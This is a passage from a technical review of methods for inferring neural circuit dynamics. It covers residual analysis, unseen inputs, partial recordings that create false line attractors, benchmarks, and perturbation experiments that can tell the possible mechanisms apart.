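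For positive $a$ and $\rho$, the error makes activity look more persistent than it is, so it is a bigger problem for claims of long memory in the prefrontal cortex than for the claim of stability.

In the extreme case, the fluctuation lasts for the whole trial. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* models variability as a small input bias that is constant within each trial and may reflect engagement or satiety. Then $\rho=1$, and the estimate is 1 for any stable population, so a leaky circuit looks like a perfect integrator. This assumption suits that study's task, in which the stimulus was the same on every trial of a given type, but would be less suitable when the evidence varies from moment to moment.

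Unrecorded areas can also form a loop with the recorded one. Suppose a local circuit amplifies its activity according to $dx/dt=0.5x+v$, while fast feedback from another area provides the input $v=-1.5x$. Residuals then follow $dx/dt=-x$ and decay, although the local circuit alone would be unstable. Stable residuals in the prefrontal cortex may therefore reflect the combined dynamics of the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to it.

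Finally, residuals reveal the dynamics only in directions in which activity fluctuates. For example, a rank-one network has weights proportional to $mn^{\top}$, and $n$ is its selection vector in terms of firing rates. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* finds that simple methods such as principal component analysis can estimate $m$. But the covariance of the activity contains explicit information about $n$ only if the external input varies in many directions. If the fluctuations are low-dimensional, residuals may therefore not reveal the selection vector, which is the most important part of a selection mechanism.

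### Two linear models of the same recordings

Residual analysis needs neurons recorded at the same time, which rules out most of the data from the 2013 experiment in which monkeys judged motion or colour. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted models to the averages instead. Their models have the form

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t), \qquad y_t = C x_t.$$

Here $x$ is a state with a few latent variables, $C$ maps it to the average activity of the recorded neurons, and $u_m$ and $u_c$ are the motion and colour inputs. In one version of the model, the inputs are fixed and the matrix $A$ changes with context, while in the other, $A$ is fixed and $B_m$ and $B_c$ change with context.

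Because the inputs are estimated from the data, they could simply reproduce the averages unless the fit restricts them. The stimuli combined six levels of motion with six levels of colour, giving 36 conditions. All conditions with the same level of motion or colour shared one input time course for that level. The researchers also penalised large inputs. To test a model, they left out one condition at a time and predicted it using the inputs estimated from the others.

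Both versions fitted similarly well. The linear models explained about 27% of the variance (a mean squared error of 0.73 on standardised responses). The researchers did not smooth the responses and included neurons that fired weakly, which may explain why this figure seems low. A more flexible model, in which an input at any time could affect activity at any other time, fitted hardly any better. The assumption of linear dynamics is therefore unlikely to limit the fit, although the flexible model also assumed that the effects of separate inputs add together.

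Some alternatives did fail. A version in which context changed only the starting state performed substantially worse, so context has to act on the dynamics or the inputs during the stimulus. Letting it change both did not improve the fit. For the first monkey, the two successful versions compare as follows:

| | Recurrent dynamics change | Inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | 16 | 18 |
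| Largest eigenvalue per step | 0.96 for motion, 0.99 for colour | 0.98 |
| Share of modes with time constants above 224 ms | 35% for motion, 41% for colour | 55% |
| Input when irrelevant | Same as when relevant | Motion 38% weaker, colour 22% weaker |
| Effect of a brief push to the activity | Grows, then decays | Decays |

The inputs change modestly between contexts. Besides becoming weaker, the motion input turns by about 33 degrees and the colour input by about 25. These changes account for the whole difference between contexts in that model. The estimates are plausible, because attention changes responses in sensory areas by similar amounts in some studies. The model with changing inputs also reproduces the 2013 plots of activity.

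Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both versions to a trained RNN whose input weights did not depend on context, and both again fitted equally well. The version with changing inputs needed very many latent variables and extreme transient amplification, which suggests that its parameters had to be fine-tuned to imitate the RNN. Neither version needed such fine-tuning for the monkey data. The comparison is imperfect because the RNN's effective input can still change with context when one describes the network by its firing rates.

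Under both models, choice signals first appear along modes that rotate and decay within about 140 to 224 milliseconds, then move to modes that last longer than 475 milliseconds and hardly rotate. Fits to the trained RNN showed no such sequence and had fewer slow modes. The prefrontal cortex thus seems to differ from a simple line attractor, whichever way context acts. The evidence is weaker for the second monkey, in which the two phases were less distinct or absent.

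Three kinds of data could decide between the models:

- **Simultaneous recordings** would make residual analysis possible in each context. If only the inputs change, the estimated matrices should be the same in both contexts. If the recurrent dynamics change, they should differ, and some residuals should grow before they decay. Upstream fluctuations that change with context could also make the matrices differ, so this test depends on the noise assumptions above.
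- **Recordings from the areas that supply the input** could show whether irrelevant signals arrive about a quarter to a third weaker. An equal signal would not rule out a change in how the prefrontal cortex receives it.
- **Direct perturbations of prefrontal activity** should produce transient growth under one model and steady decay under the other, with intermediate results if both mechanisms operate. Briefly removing the motion or colour evidence from the stimulus would produce only subtle differences.

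Mante points out that residual dynamics also lead to quantitative predictions about small perturbations, so an experimenter could estimate the matrices from natural variability and then test them directly by applying such perturbations.

### Inferring inputs and dynamics together

Many newer methods estimate unseen inputs along with the dynamics, and they need some preference among inputs to obtain a single answer. The one-variable example shows how much this preference matters. Every system $dx/dt=ax+(1-at)$ that starts at zero gives $x=t$. If a method prefers small inputs, it minimises

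$$\int_0^1 (1-at)^2\,dt = 1-a+\frac{a^2}{3},$$

which is smallest at $a=1.5$. The method would thus report strongly unstable dynamics. If it instead prefers inputs that change little over time, it would choose $a=0$ and report no recurrent dynamics at all. The data are the same in both cases and the fit is perfect.

In *iLQR-VAE*, Schimel, Kao and colleagues (2022) call the problem degenerate in general and do not guarantee that their method finds the true solution. The method trains an RNN and uses an algorithm from control theory to find the inputs that best balance fitting the data against matching a prior, the assumed distribution of the inputs. Early in training, the method fits the data mostly through large inputs, which shrink as the RNN learns the dynamics.

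One version of the prior assumes that inputs are mostly weak, with occasional strong events. In a test on a three-variable linear system, where events arrived on about 3% of 1,000 time steps, the method recovered 94% of the variance in the inputs and almost exactly the right eigenvalues. LFADS, an earlier method whose prior assumes continuous, smoothly varying input, recovered 5% of the input variance. Rare events make the problem easier because the state evolves freely between them, so the recurrent dynamics can be inferred from how it decays. The method also outperformed LFADS when the true inputs varied smoothly, recovering 81% against 29%, so the prior does not explain the whole difference. Schimel and colleagues think the gap on smooth inputs may reflect the difficulty of training LFADS on little data.

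They also applied the method to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey that reached for one target after another. The estimated inputs rose around the time a target appeared and began to fall about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved. This fits the view that input prepares a movement and recurrent dynamics then carry it out. But the true inputs were unknown, and the exact timing is uncertain because the method used data from the whole recording to estimate the input at each moment.

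This ambiguity still limits current methods. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a flexible way to estimate nonlinear dynamics but assumes no external input, and calls inferring the dynamics and input together "an inherently degenerate problem".

*BRAID* (2025) gives its model the measured stimuli and also trains it to forecast future neural activity, which helps separate the effects of the stimuli from recurrent dynamics. In recordings from the motor cortex, including the sensory stimuli improved both the fit and the forecasts. Unmeasured inputs can still appear as recurrent dynamics.

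The balance between input and recurrence may also change within a single decision. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* uses a method called FINDR to divide the estimated flow field into an autonomous part and an input-driven part. In a representative recording from the frontal cortex, inputs drove most of the early movement, and the autonomous dynamics became dominant later. The average trajectories followed a nearly straight line for the first 330 milliseconds, as they would along a line attractor, but individual trials diverged from the line, and the autonomous dynamics were slow in both dimensions of the model. A line attractor would instead pull diverging trials back toward the line from the start.

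### Recording several areas at once

Researchers can observe part of the input by recording the areas that supply it. In *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*, Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025) extended LFADS to several areas. Their model, MR-LFADS, has one RNN per area and separates three influences on each area's activity: its recurrent dynamics, signals from other recorded areas, and input from unrecorded areas. It penalizes input from unrecorded areas ten times as heavily as signals between recorded areas, so it infers outside input only when the recorded areas cannot account for the activity.

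Simulations with known mechanisms showed that a model can reproduce neural activity well but place a computation in the wrong brain area. In one simulation, an upstream area sent a noisy stimulus to a downstream area, which accumulated it to reach a decision. Liu and colleagues compared versions of their model that reproduced the activity about equally well. The version that derived the signals between areas from each area's reconstructed firing rates correctly placed the accumulation downstream. Versions that derived these signals from less constrained internal variables wrongly placed it upstream, so the upstream area sent out a decision that had already been accumulated.

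Another simulation shows that supplying measured stimuli can make a model worse. Each area had to remember one stimulus that reached it directly and another that arrived through a neighbouring area. Models that received all the stimuli as inputs to every area made little use of communication between areas, because the inputs already provided the same information. Supplying a measured stimulus therefore helps only if the model feeds it into the correct areas.

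Liu and colleagues then fitted MR-LFADS to recordings from five regions in mice that chose between two responses after hearing a tone. They left out all trials in which light had silenced the anterior lateral motor cortex. To predict those trials, they removed the signals from this area in the fitted model. The model correctly predicted that the thalamic regions with strong connections to the area would change most and the midbrain reticular nucleus least. This result supports the model's account of communication between areas, but it tests the dynamics within each area less directly.

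Favoring communication between recorded areas could lead the model to wrong inferences when an unrecorded area drives several recorded ones, because the shared drive can look like a signal from one recorded area to another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passive recordings alone cannot resolve this, and suggest that the model may be most useful for choosing which circuit perturbations to try.

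## Fitting models when only some neurons are recorded

Besides missing input from other areas, experimenters don't record most neurons within the area they study. These unrecorded neurons can lead to wrong conclusions even when the input is known exactly.

Researchers usually record a sample of neurons, train a model to reproduce their activity, and then analyse the model's fixed points and time constants as if they belonged to the brain. The model may be an RNN with one unit for each recorded neuron, or have only a few latent variables, like the linear models of the monkey recordings. A close fit to the recordings is often the main evidence that the model's flow field matches the circuit's.

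### The line attractor score

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, introduced a simple summary of such a model. If $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are its two longest time constants, the line attractor score is

$$\log_2\frac{\hat\tau_1}{\hat\tau_2}.$$

They took a score above 1, meaning that the longest time constant is more than twice the next, as a sign of an approximate line attractor. They applied the score to models of recordings from the mouse hypothalamus and concluded that a line attractor there encodes an aggressive state. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024) found ramping and persistent activity along an approximate line attractor both when mice attacked and when they watched other mice fight. The study also tested the attractor by stimulating neurons.

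The threshold is lenient. Time constants of 25 and 10 milliseconds give a score of 1.3, although neither is long enough to hold a memory for a second. Researchers therefore have to compare the longest time constant with the duration of the behaviour as well as with the second longest. A more serious problem is that both time constants come from the fitted model and may not exist in the circuit.

### A feedforward chain with a high score

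In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the practice on two simulated 500-unit circuits, each able to integrate an input signal. One was an approximate line attractor whose weight matrix had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the rest at 0.2. Its time constants were 1,000 and 1.25 times the leak time constant, which gives a true score of 9.6. The other was a feedforward chain whose eigenvalues were all zero, so all its time constants equalled the leak time constant and its true score was 0.

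The links of the chain were patterns spread across all the units. Every link had an extra connection to the last one, which kept most of the activity within a few dimensions.

Qian and colleagues sampled 5% of the units from each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each sample. They gave the models the exact input signal, so unseen input could not explain any errors. Both models reproduced the sampled activity very well, and in both the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next, which gives a score above 6. The sentiment network trained on Yelp reviews had time constants of about 1,000 and 100 words, which gives a score of only 3.3, even though its line attractor passed several direct tests.

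The small number of latent variables helps explain the mistake. A chain of five variables can hold a signal for only about five leak time constants, but the simulated recording lasted 50, so a five-variable model can reproduce such slow activity only with a large eigenvalue.

This becomes more likely when researchers choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains a set share of the variance, as they often do. For these two circuits, that rule would select at most two variables, which favours a line attractor even more strongly.

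### Two neurons, one recorded

The same error appears in a circuit of just two neurons. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight $w$, and nothing excites neuron 2:

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -z_1 + w z_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = -z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

Each neuron receives independent noise of the same strength, scaled so that an isolated neuron would have variance 1. Both time constants of the circuit equal 1. Suppose an experimenter records only $z_1$ and fits $dz_1/dt=-z_1+a z_1+\text{noise}$.

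Neuron 2 has variance 1. In the steady state, its covariance with neuron 1 is $w/2$, and neuron 1 has variance $1+w^2/2$. The best linear guess of the hidden activity from the recorded activity is therefore

$$z_2 \approx \frac{w/2}{1+w^2/2}\,z_1.$$

For $w=4$, this is $\tfrac{2}{9}z_1$, so the hidden input $wz_2$ looks on average like $\tfrac{8}{9}z_1$. The fit treats this input as excitation of neuron 1 by itself, with $a=\tfrac89$. The fitted neuron decays at a rate of only $1-\tfrac89=\tfrac19$, so its time constant is 9. For any $w$, the fitted time constant is

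$$\hat\tau = 1+\frac{w^2}{2}.$$

More data would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise. The fitted model also has exactly the right variance. For a single neuron recorded from any stable linear circuit with this kind of noise, the fitted time constant equals the neuron's variance divided by the variance it would have alone. Any hidden input that raises the variance therefore makes the neuron look slower.

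A few other circuits follow from the same rule:

| Circuit | Recorded neuron | Longest true time constant | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 excites neuron 1, $w=4$ | Neuron 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Same circuit | Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neurons excite each other, $w=0.8$ | Either | 5 | 2.8 |
| Chain of 500 neurons, each link $w=1$ | Last in the chain | 1 | 25 |

The second row is correct because no unrecorded neuron drives neuron 2. The accuracy of the fit therefore depends on whether the unrecorded neurons affect the recorded ones, and not just on how many there are.

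In the first row, the recording contains evidence that the fitted model is wrong. The correlation between $z_1$ now and $z_1$ after a time $t$ is $e^{-t}(1+\tfrac89 t)$, whereas the fitted model predicts $e^{-t/9}$. Estimating the time constant from the correlation after one time unit gives 2.7, and after three time units it gives 1.8. If the neuron decayed with a single time constant of 9, every delay would give 9. Comparing several delays is therefore an easy way to check a simple model. The check is less decisive for a model with several latent variables, which can more easily match the correlations with the wrong dynamics.

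### Why symmetric networks are safer

For a linear network of any size, let r stand for the recorded neurons and h for the hidden ones. $J_{rh}$ then contains the weights from hidden to recorded neurons, and $S$ is the covariance of the activity. With unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, the result that Qian and colleagues derive can be written as

$$\hat J = J_{rr} + J_{rh}\,S_{hr}\,S_{rr}^{-1}.$$

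The fitted weights are the true weights among the recorded neurons plus a correction. The factor $S_{hr}S_{rr}^{-1}$ predicts the hidden activity from the recorded activity, and $J_{rh}$ converts that prediction into its effect on the recorded neurons. With $w=4$, the correction is $4\times\tfrac29=\tfrac89$, as above.

In a symmetric network, the correction cannot create a time constant longer than the longest real one. The eigenvectors are orthogonal, so each mode fluctuates independently. Its variance is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is also its time constant, so only slow modes can have large fluctuations. For a single recorded neuron, the fitted time constant is a weighted average of the true ones. In the third row of the table, the true values are 5 and 0.56, and their average is 2.8.

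Large fluctuations can come from slow decay, but in a non-normal network they can also arise when one activity pattern amplifies noise from another, even though both patterns decay quickly. If the source of that noise isn't recorded, the fitted model wrongly attributes the large variance to slow decay.

Qian and colleagues prove that the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones for all normal networks, including symmetric ones. They also prove that a nearly perfect symmetric line attractor remains detectable when few neurons are recorded. Suppose such a network has the eigenvalues given above, and an experimenter records 25 of its 500 neurons. If the line is spread evenly across the neurons, the bound from their proof implies that the longest fitted time constant is at least about 32 and the next is at most 1.25. The score would then be at least 4.7, although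 the longest fitted time constant could be much shorter than the true value of 1,000.

The guarantee does not cover the gap between time constants, which determines the score. For example, if the recorded neurons take part in only one of two equally slow modes, a plane attractor will look like a line attractor. The result also doesn't help an experimenter decide whether a real circuit is normal, and they can't assume it is, because connections in the brain are generally not symmetric.

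Qian and colleagues applied the theory to a chain in which the experimenter records only a fixed number of neurons at the output end. The fit recovers the connections between recorded neurons but adds a false one from the earliest recorded neuron to itself. As the unrecorded part of the chain gets longer, the weight of this false connection approaches 1, so the neuron appears to hold its activity indefinitely.

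### False fixed points and limit cycles

Low-rank networks are popular models of cortex because their activity occupies few dimensions. The two-neuron circuit is the smallest example, with rank one. Qian and colleagues simulated larger low-rank networks in which every eigenvalue was also zero. When they fitted models to 5% of the 500 neurons, a rank-two network appeared to have an approximate line attractor and a rank-three network an approximate plane attractor. The fitted models reproduced the observed activity almost perfectly.

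A linear fit to stable activity does not produce an eigenvalue of $J$ above 1, because the model's activity would then grow without limit. A network of tanh units can have such eigenvalues because its firing rates saturate, which keeps activity bounded. If the network has no biases, an eigenvalue above 1 makes the origin unstable, so the state must settle elsewhere, in attractors that the recorded circuit lacks.

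Qian and colleagues found false stable fixed points and false limit cycles of this kind. One of their original networks had eigenvalues of $0.5\pm0.5i$, so a small disturbance would rotate and die away with a time constant of 2. When they fitted models to 10% of its neurons, the corresponding eigenvalues had real parts above 1, and the models oscillated indefinitely. Four fitting methods produced false limit cycles, so a single algorithm is unlikely to be the cause.

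Adding hidden units to the model may not solve the problem. Qian and colleagues added 200 when fitting a model to a network with 10% of its neurons recorded, and the model still overestimated the eigenvalues. Hidden units let the model represent the correct mechanism, but training doesn't particularly favor it. As an earlier section described, gradient descent from small weights tends to find persistent modes even when other solutions exist. Methods that join several successive measurements into a longer vector didn't appear to distinguish the two integrators either.

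### A predictor with the wrong connections

These results raise the question of how much we can conclude about a mechanism from a model that predicts well. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied this question in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, using a simulated zebrafish circuit that turns visual motion into swimming. They modelled 36 units and knew every connection between them.

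A language model wrote and revised candidate programs, and a search kept those that best predicted activity over the next 256 milliseconds. The programs received the sensory signals as well as past activity. Training and testing used three patterns of visual motion. On these, the best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but its error rose sharply on a fourth pattern that had been held back.

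Lueckmann and colleagues then used Jacobians to compare the program's connections with the real ones. In the true circuit, a group of units called the late pretectum receives signals from the early pretectum, and its units are not connected to each other. The program largely lacked the connections from the early pretectum and had false ones within the late pretectum. As in the two-neuron example, it replaced a signal from elsewhere with internal memory.

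In another run, the search received information about the circuit's structure, including which connections exist but not their signs or strengths. The best program recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative connection strengths. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller, and its error in the response to a disturbance was more than five times smaller. It also predicted the new pattern of motion much better.

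Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because the information given to the search ruled out connections within the late pretectum, where the unconstrained program went wrong. The signs and strengths of the connections are better evidence of improvement, because the search had to infer them from the activity.

The simulation also shows that a prediction benchmark that omits sensory input can rank the true circuit below a rule that assumes activity will stay at its recent average. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without this input, its activity decayed, and it predicted worse than the rule.

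### The right state with the wrong dynamics

Researchers often support a fitted model by showing that its latent variables contain a meaningful quantity, such as the strength of the evidence or the intensity of an aggressive state. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested how much this shows about the dynamics. They used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic model of how a nerve fibre produces electrical impulses. The equations contain three hidden variables, $n$, $m$ and $h$, which represent the opening and closing of ion channels, and $m$ changes fastest.

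Zang and colleagues trained models only on simulated current and voltage. After training, they fitted a map from each model's latent state and the voltage to the three hidden variables. They used the chain rule to convert the model's dynamics into a rate of change for each hidden variable, and compared these rates with those given by the true equations.

When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the map recovered $m$ with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The $R^2$ for the rate of change of $m$ at the same data points was only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the number of latent variables. Correct dynamics can score highly on this test. When Zang and colleagues applied it to the true system expressed in two other sets of coordinates, the scores were 0.995 and 0.970.

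Two details help explain the gap. The voltage alone predicted $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.976, so most of the success in recovering $m$ did not depend on the latent state. In addition, small errors in a fast variable become large errors in its rate of change. If $e$ is the error in $m$ and $\tau_m$ its time constant, the error in the rate is

$$-\frac{e}{\tau_m} + \text{the model's departure from the true equation at the decoded state}.$$

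With a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in $m$ contributes an error of 0.05 per millisecond to the rate. The two terms can also reinforce or cancel each other, so models that recover $m$ equally well can have very different dynamics.

The result held for several types of model, although the models were not perfect predictors and the result depends partly on the fitted maps. The best predictor that Zang and colleagues tested recovered $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.993, but the rate of change of $m$ with an $R^2$ of only 0.41. Finding a meaningful variable in a model's latent state is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right flow field.

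### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the true flow field behind real recordings, so developers need simulated data to find out which fitting methods they can trust. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated spikes from networks trained on tasks and lets developers compare a fitted model with the original network. It uses these networks because the chaotic systems common in earlier tests perform no task and usually receive no external input.

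The 2025 version has three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, the set of 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues analysed, and the control of a simulated arm. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, the expanded version from October 2026, adds a memory task based on oscillations and a comparison task with nearly chaotic dynamics. It judges fitted models by three criteria:

| Criterion | Measure when the original network is known | Measure for real recordings |
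|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | **Rate $R^2$**: how well predicted firing rates match the true ones | **Co-smoothing**: how well the model predicts spikes of neurons it did not receive |
| Simplicity | **State $R^2$**: how much of the model's latent activity a linear map can predict from the true state | **Cycle consistency**: how much of the latent activity a linear map can recover from the predicted firing rates |
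| Input accuracy | **Input $R^2$**: how well a linear map can predict the true inputs from the inferred ones | Usually none, because the true inputs are unknown |

State $R^2$ measures how well the true state predicts the model's state. If the prediction ran the other way, a model could score perfectly while containing any amount of activity that the true system lacks. Cycle consistency tests for latent activity that has no effect on the predicted firing rates, since a model can contain such activity without fitting the data any worse.

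The memory task shows that choosing a model by reconstruction alone can be misleading. The original network stores a stimulus in the timing of its oscillation relative to a reference rhythm, but in models fitted with LFADS, the stimulus appeared to be stored in average firing rates. As the fitted models grew larger, their reconstruction improved (Rate $R^2$ rose from 0.68 to 0.77) while their latent activity became less accurate (State $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92).

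On the arm task, a linear model appeared to capture the original network's activity, even though the same kind of model failed on the much simpler flip-flop. All the models received detailed signals about the arm and the target as input, and these could account for much of the structure in their activity.

However, state $R^2$ and cycle consistency would not catch the false time constant in the two-neuron example. Both would be perfect, because the model's only latent variable, $z_1$, is a real part of the circuit and appears directly in the recording. The error is in its decay rate. The toolkit also compares fixed points, dynamical similarity and Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge. Comparing the exponents would reveal the error, since the true value is $-1$ and the fitted value is $-\tfrac19$, but this requires the original system.

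Duran Urriago's thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), applied the benchmark to a decision task and found that models could fit the data without preserving the original network's characteristic time scales. A benchmark for claims about line attractors should therefore score time constants directly and include feedforward chains among its test systems.

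### Recording more neurons

Recording more of the circuit reduces the error, but the share of neurons recorded can matter more than their number. Take a large rank-one network with strong weights and no true eigenvalue other than zero, and suppose that the experimenter records a random share $f$ of its neurons. From the formula for the fitted weights, the longest fitted time constant is approximately

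$$\hat\tau \approx \frac{2}{f}-1.$$

Recording 5% of the neurons gives 39, recording half gives 3, and recording all of them gives the correct value of 1. Qian and colleagues use a simpler approximation, which drops a term that is negligible only when the recorded share is small. In their approximation, the fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 for strong weights regardless of the share recorded.

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, make a more favourable case for larger recordings. They analysed a simple network with two stable states and asked how accurately an experimenter could estimate the rate at which the state leaves the region between them. When the recorded neurons are a small part of the network, the error is proportional to

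$$\frac{\tau_{\text{latent}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{obs}}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{latent}}$ is the time scale of the process and $N_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of recorded neurons. Four times as many neurons halve the error. A process that is ten times slower needs 100 times as many neurons for the same accuracy. Dinc and colleagues estimate that predicting neural activity over several seconds may require recordings from millions of neurons, even though thousands may be enough to read out what the activity represents at one moment.

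The two results differ because the slow process really exists in the network with two stable states, and each additional neuron helps to measure it. In the non-normal network, the slow process appears in the fitted model only because some neurons were not recorded, so a larger sample helps only if it leaves less of the circuit unrecorded. An experimenter who does not know which kind of circuit is present can discard neurons from the recording and refit the model. If the longest time constant keeps growing as neurons are removed, it may be an artefact. A stable value suggests that the slow process is real but does not prove it, because even the full recording may contain only a tiny part of the circuit.

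### Using anatomy

A wiring diagram can help by showing which recorded neurons receive connections from unrecorded ones. In the two-neuron example, suppose anatomy shows that neuron 1 does not excite itself and receives input from one hidden neuron. Its variance of 9 must then come from that input, so $1+w^2/2=9$ and $w=\pm4$. This removes the false time constant. The sign of $w$ remains unknown, because reversing the sign of both the connection and the hidden neuron's activity leaves the recording unchanged. Knowing whether the hidden neuron is excitatory or inhibitory would determine the sign.

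This calculation assumes that the noise strength is known and only one neuron is hidden. The zebrafish simulation provides stronger evidence that a wiring diagram without weights can be useful, but Lueckmann and colleagues recorded all 36 units and left partial recordings to future work. A test in a real larval zebrafish may soon be possible, because one animal's whole-brain activity has already been recorded and its synapse-level wiring diagram is due for release. It is still unknown whether anatomy can make up for unrecorded neurons in a large circuit.

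### Assuming low rank

Restricting a model to low-rank weights reduces the number of solutions that fit the same activity. Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *JEDI* that this can help recover a network's dynamics. Their method uses a shared model to generate separate recurrent weights for each trial. When they fitted it to a simulated network performing the MemoryPro task, it recovered the approximate ring of fixed points known from earlier work.

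A second test, which drove a network of 200 units with sine waves of different frequencies, is less convincing. The eigenvalues of the fitted low-rank weights spread further along the imaginary axis as the frequency rose, a pattern that standard full-rank fits did not show. But the external input set the frequency, and the original network's recurrent weights did not change with it. The fitted equation has no term for external input, so it had to represent the rhythm in the activity as recurrent dynamics.

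Restricting a model to low-rank weights does not solve the problem of unrecorded neurons either, since Qian and colleagues found some of their clearest false attractors in low-rank circuits. They also cite an experiment in which O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated neurons in the monkey motor cortex with light. Models with unconstrained weights did not readily predict the response, while low-rank models captured how quickly the activity returned to a low-dimensional subspace. This is good evidence that activity decays quickly outside that subspace, but a false line attractor lies inside it, so testing for one requires stimulation that moves activity along the supposed line.

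## Designing perturbations that distinguish mechanisms

Activity during normal behaviour covers only a small part of state space, and rival mechanisms often differ most outside that part. A perturbation moves the state off its usual path. The state may then return, stay where it is or move further away, and each outcome rules out some flow fields. For example, the three systems from an earlier section that share an average trajectory respond differently to the same small displacement.

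The main tools are electrical microstimulation, which passes a small current through an electrode, and optogenetics. In optogenetics, researchers make neurons produce light-sensitive proteins and then excite or silence those neurons with light. Sensory stimuli can also serve as perturbations, as the tones did in the rat experiment, but other brain areas process them before the signals reach the recorded neurons.

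### What each mechanism predicts

The coding direction is the direction in state space that separates the stored values, such as plans to move left or right. A push along it immediately changes the value an observer would read from the activity, while a perpendicular push leaves that value unchanged at first.

| Mechanism | Push along the coding direction | Push across the coding direction |
|---|---|---|
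| Point attractor held in place by a constant input | Decays | Decays |
| Line attractor | Persists | Decays, but can leave a lasting shift along the line |
| Pair of attractors | Decays if small, switches the stored value if large | Decays, unless it carries the state over the boundary |
| Feedforward chain | Lasts until the activity runs off the end | Can appear later along the coding direction, then disappears |

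The lasting shift in the second row is $s\cdot i$, the product of the selection vector and the push.

A chain's response depends on which link receives the push. Take the earlier chain of 100 units with a leak of 10 milliseconds, in which the summed activity is the stored value. A push to the first unit lasts about a second, while a push to the last unit falls to 37% within 10 milliseconds. A push shared equally among all the units lies exactly along the coding direction, and the fraction of it that remains after time $t$ is about

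$$1-\frac{t}{D\tau},$$

where $D$ is the number of units. Half is left after half a second. A line attractor would still hold all of it, so an experimenter who measures the response for only 50 milliseconds would have to detect a difference of 5%.

Averaging over trials can make a pair of attractors look like a line attractor. Suppose the two stored values are $1$ and $-1$, and a push switches one trial in five from $1$ to $-1$. The average falls to 0.6 and stays there, as it would if the push had moved the state by 0.4 along a line attractor on every trial. Single trials distinguish the two cases, because with a pair of attractors no trial settles near 0.6.

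### Two end points in the mouse frontal cortex

Hidehiko Inagaki, Lorenzo Fontolan, Sandro Romani and Karel Svoboda applied this kind of test in 2019 to mice that had to remember a planned movement through a delay. Neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) keep firing during the delay, and the team wanted to know what sustains this firing. The candidates included slow processes inside single cells, a continuous attractor and a small number of discrete attractors.

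Recordings from inside individual neurons counted against the single-cell explanation. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) reports that researchers injected current into cells and found that their internal dynamics did not slow during the delay. The number of spike bursts did not change either.

To distinguish the two kinds of attractor, the researchers used light to shift ALM activity briefly during the delay. On a continuous attractor, the activity should have stayed near its new level. Instead it moved towards one of two end points, one for each movement direction. It usually returned to the original end point, but sometimes it went to the other one, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. These results are hard to reconcile with a continuous attractor along the choice direction.

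The return alone would not have shown that ALM stores the choice, because another area could store it and send ALM a constant input $u$ of $1$ or $-1$. If ALM followed $dx/dt=-x+u$, its activity would return to $u$ after any push, even though ALM has no memory. The switches are stronger evidence, because a push to ALM could not produce a lasting switch unless it also changed the area that stores the choice. ALM must therefore at least influence the memory, but the attractors could belong to a loop between ALM and other areas.

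### Weak signals that change a choice

Perturbations across the coding direction led to a more complicated picture of ALM. In *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023) used recordings to estimate how much each pattern of activity influences the animal's choice. The choice signal grew as it passed through a sequence of directions in state space. Activity along the early directions differed little between left and right trials but had a large estimated influence on behaviour, while activity along the late directions differed a lot but had little estimated influence. The estimates also implied that many neurons that fire more for one choice push the animal towards the other.

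They then used targeted photostimulation to test these estimates. Activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones in sequence and biased the mice's choices as predicted. This excludes a circuit in which the choice signal sustains itself and activity outside the coding direction has no effect, but it doesn't exclude attractors at the end of the sequence.

A system with two variables can have both features:

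$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + 10y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

Here $x$ is the coding direction, with attractors at $1$ and $-1$, and $y$ is an early direction that is normally silent. Switching the state from $x=-1$ takes a push larger than 1 along $x$ but only larger than about 0.16 along $y$, because the link from $y$ to $x$ amplifies the push before it decays. As in the amplifying chains described earlier, the most influential direction has almost no variance in normal activity.

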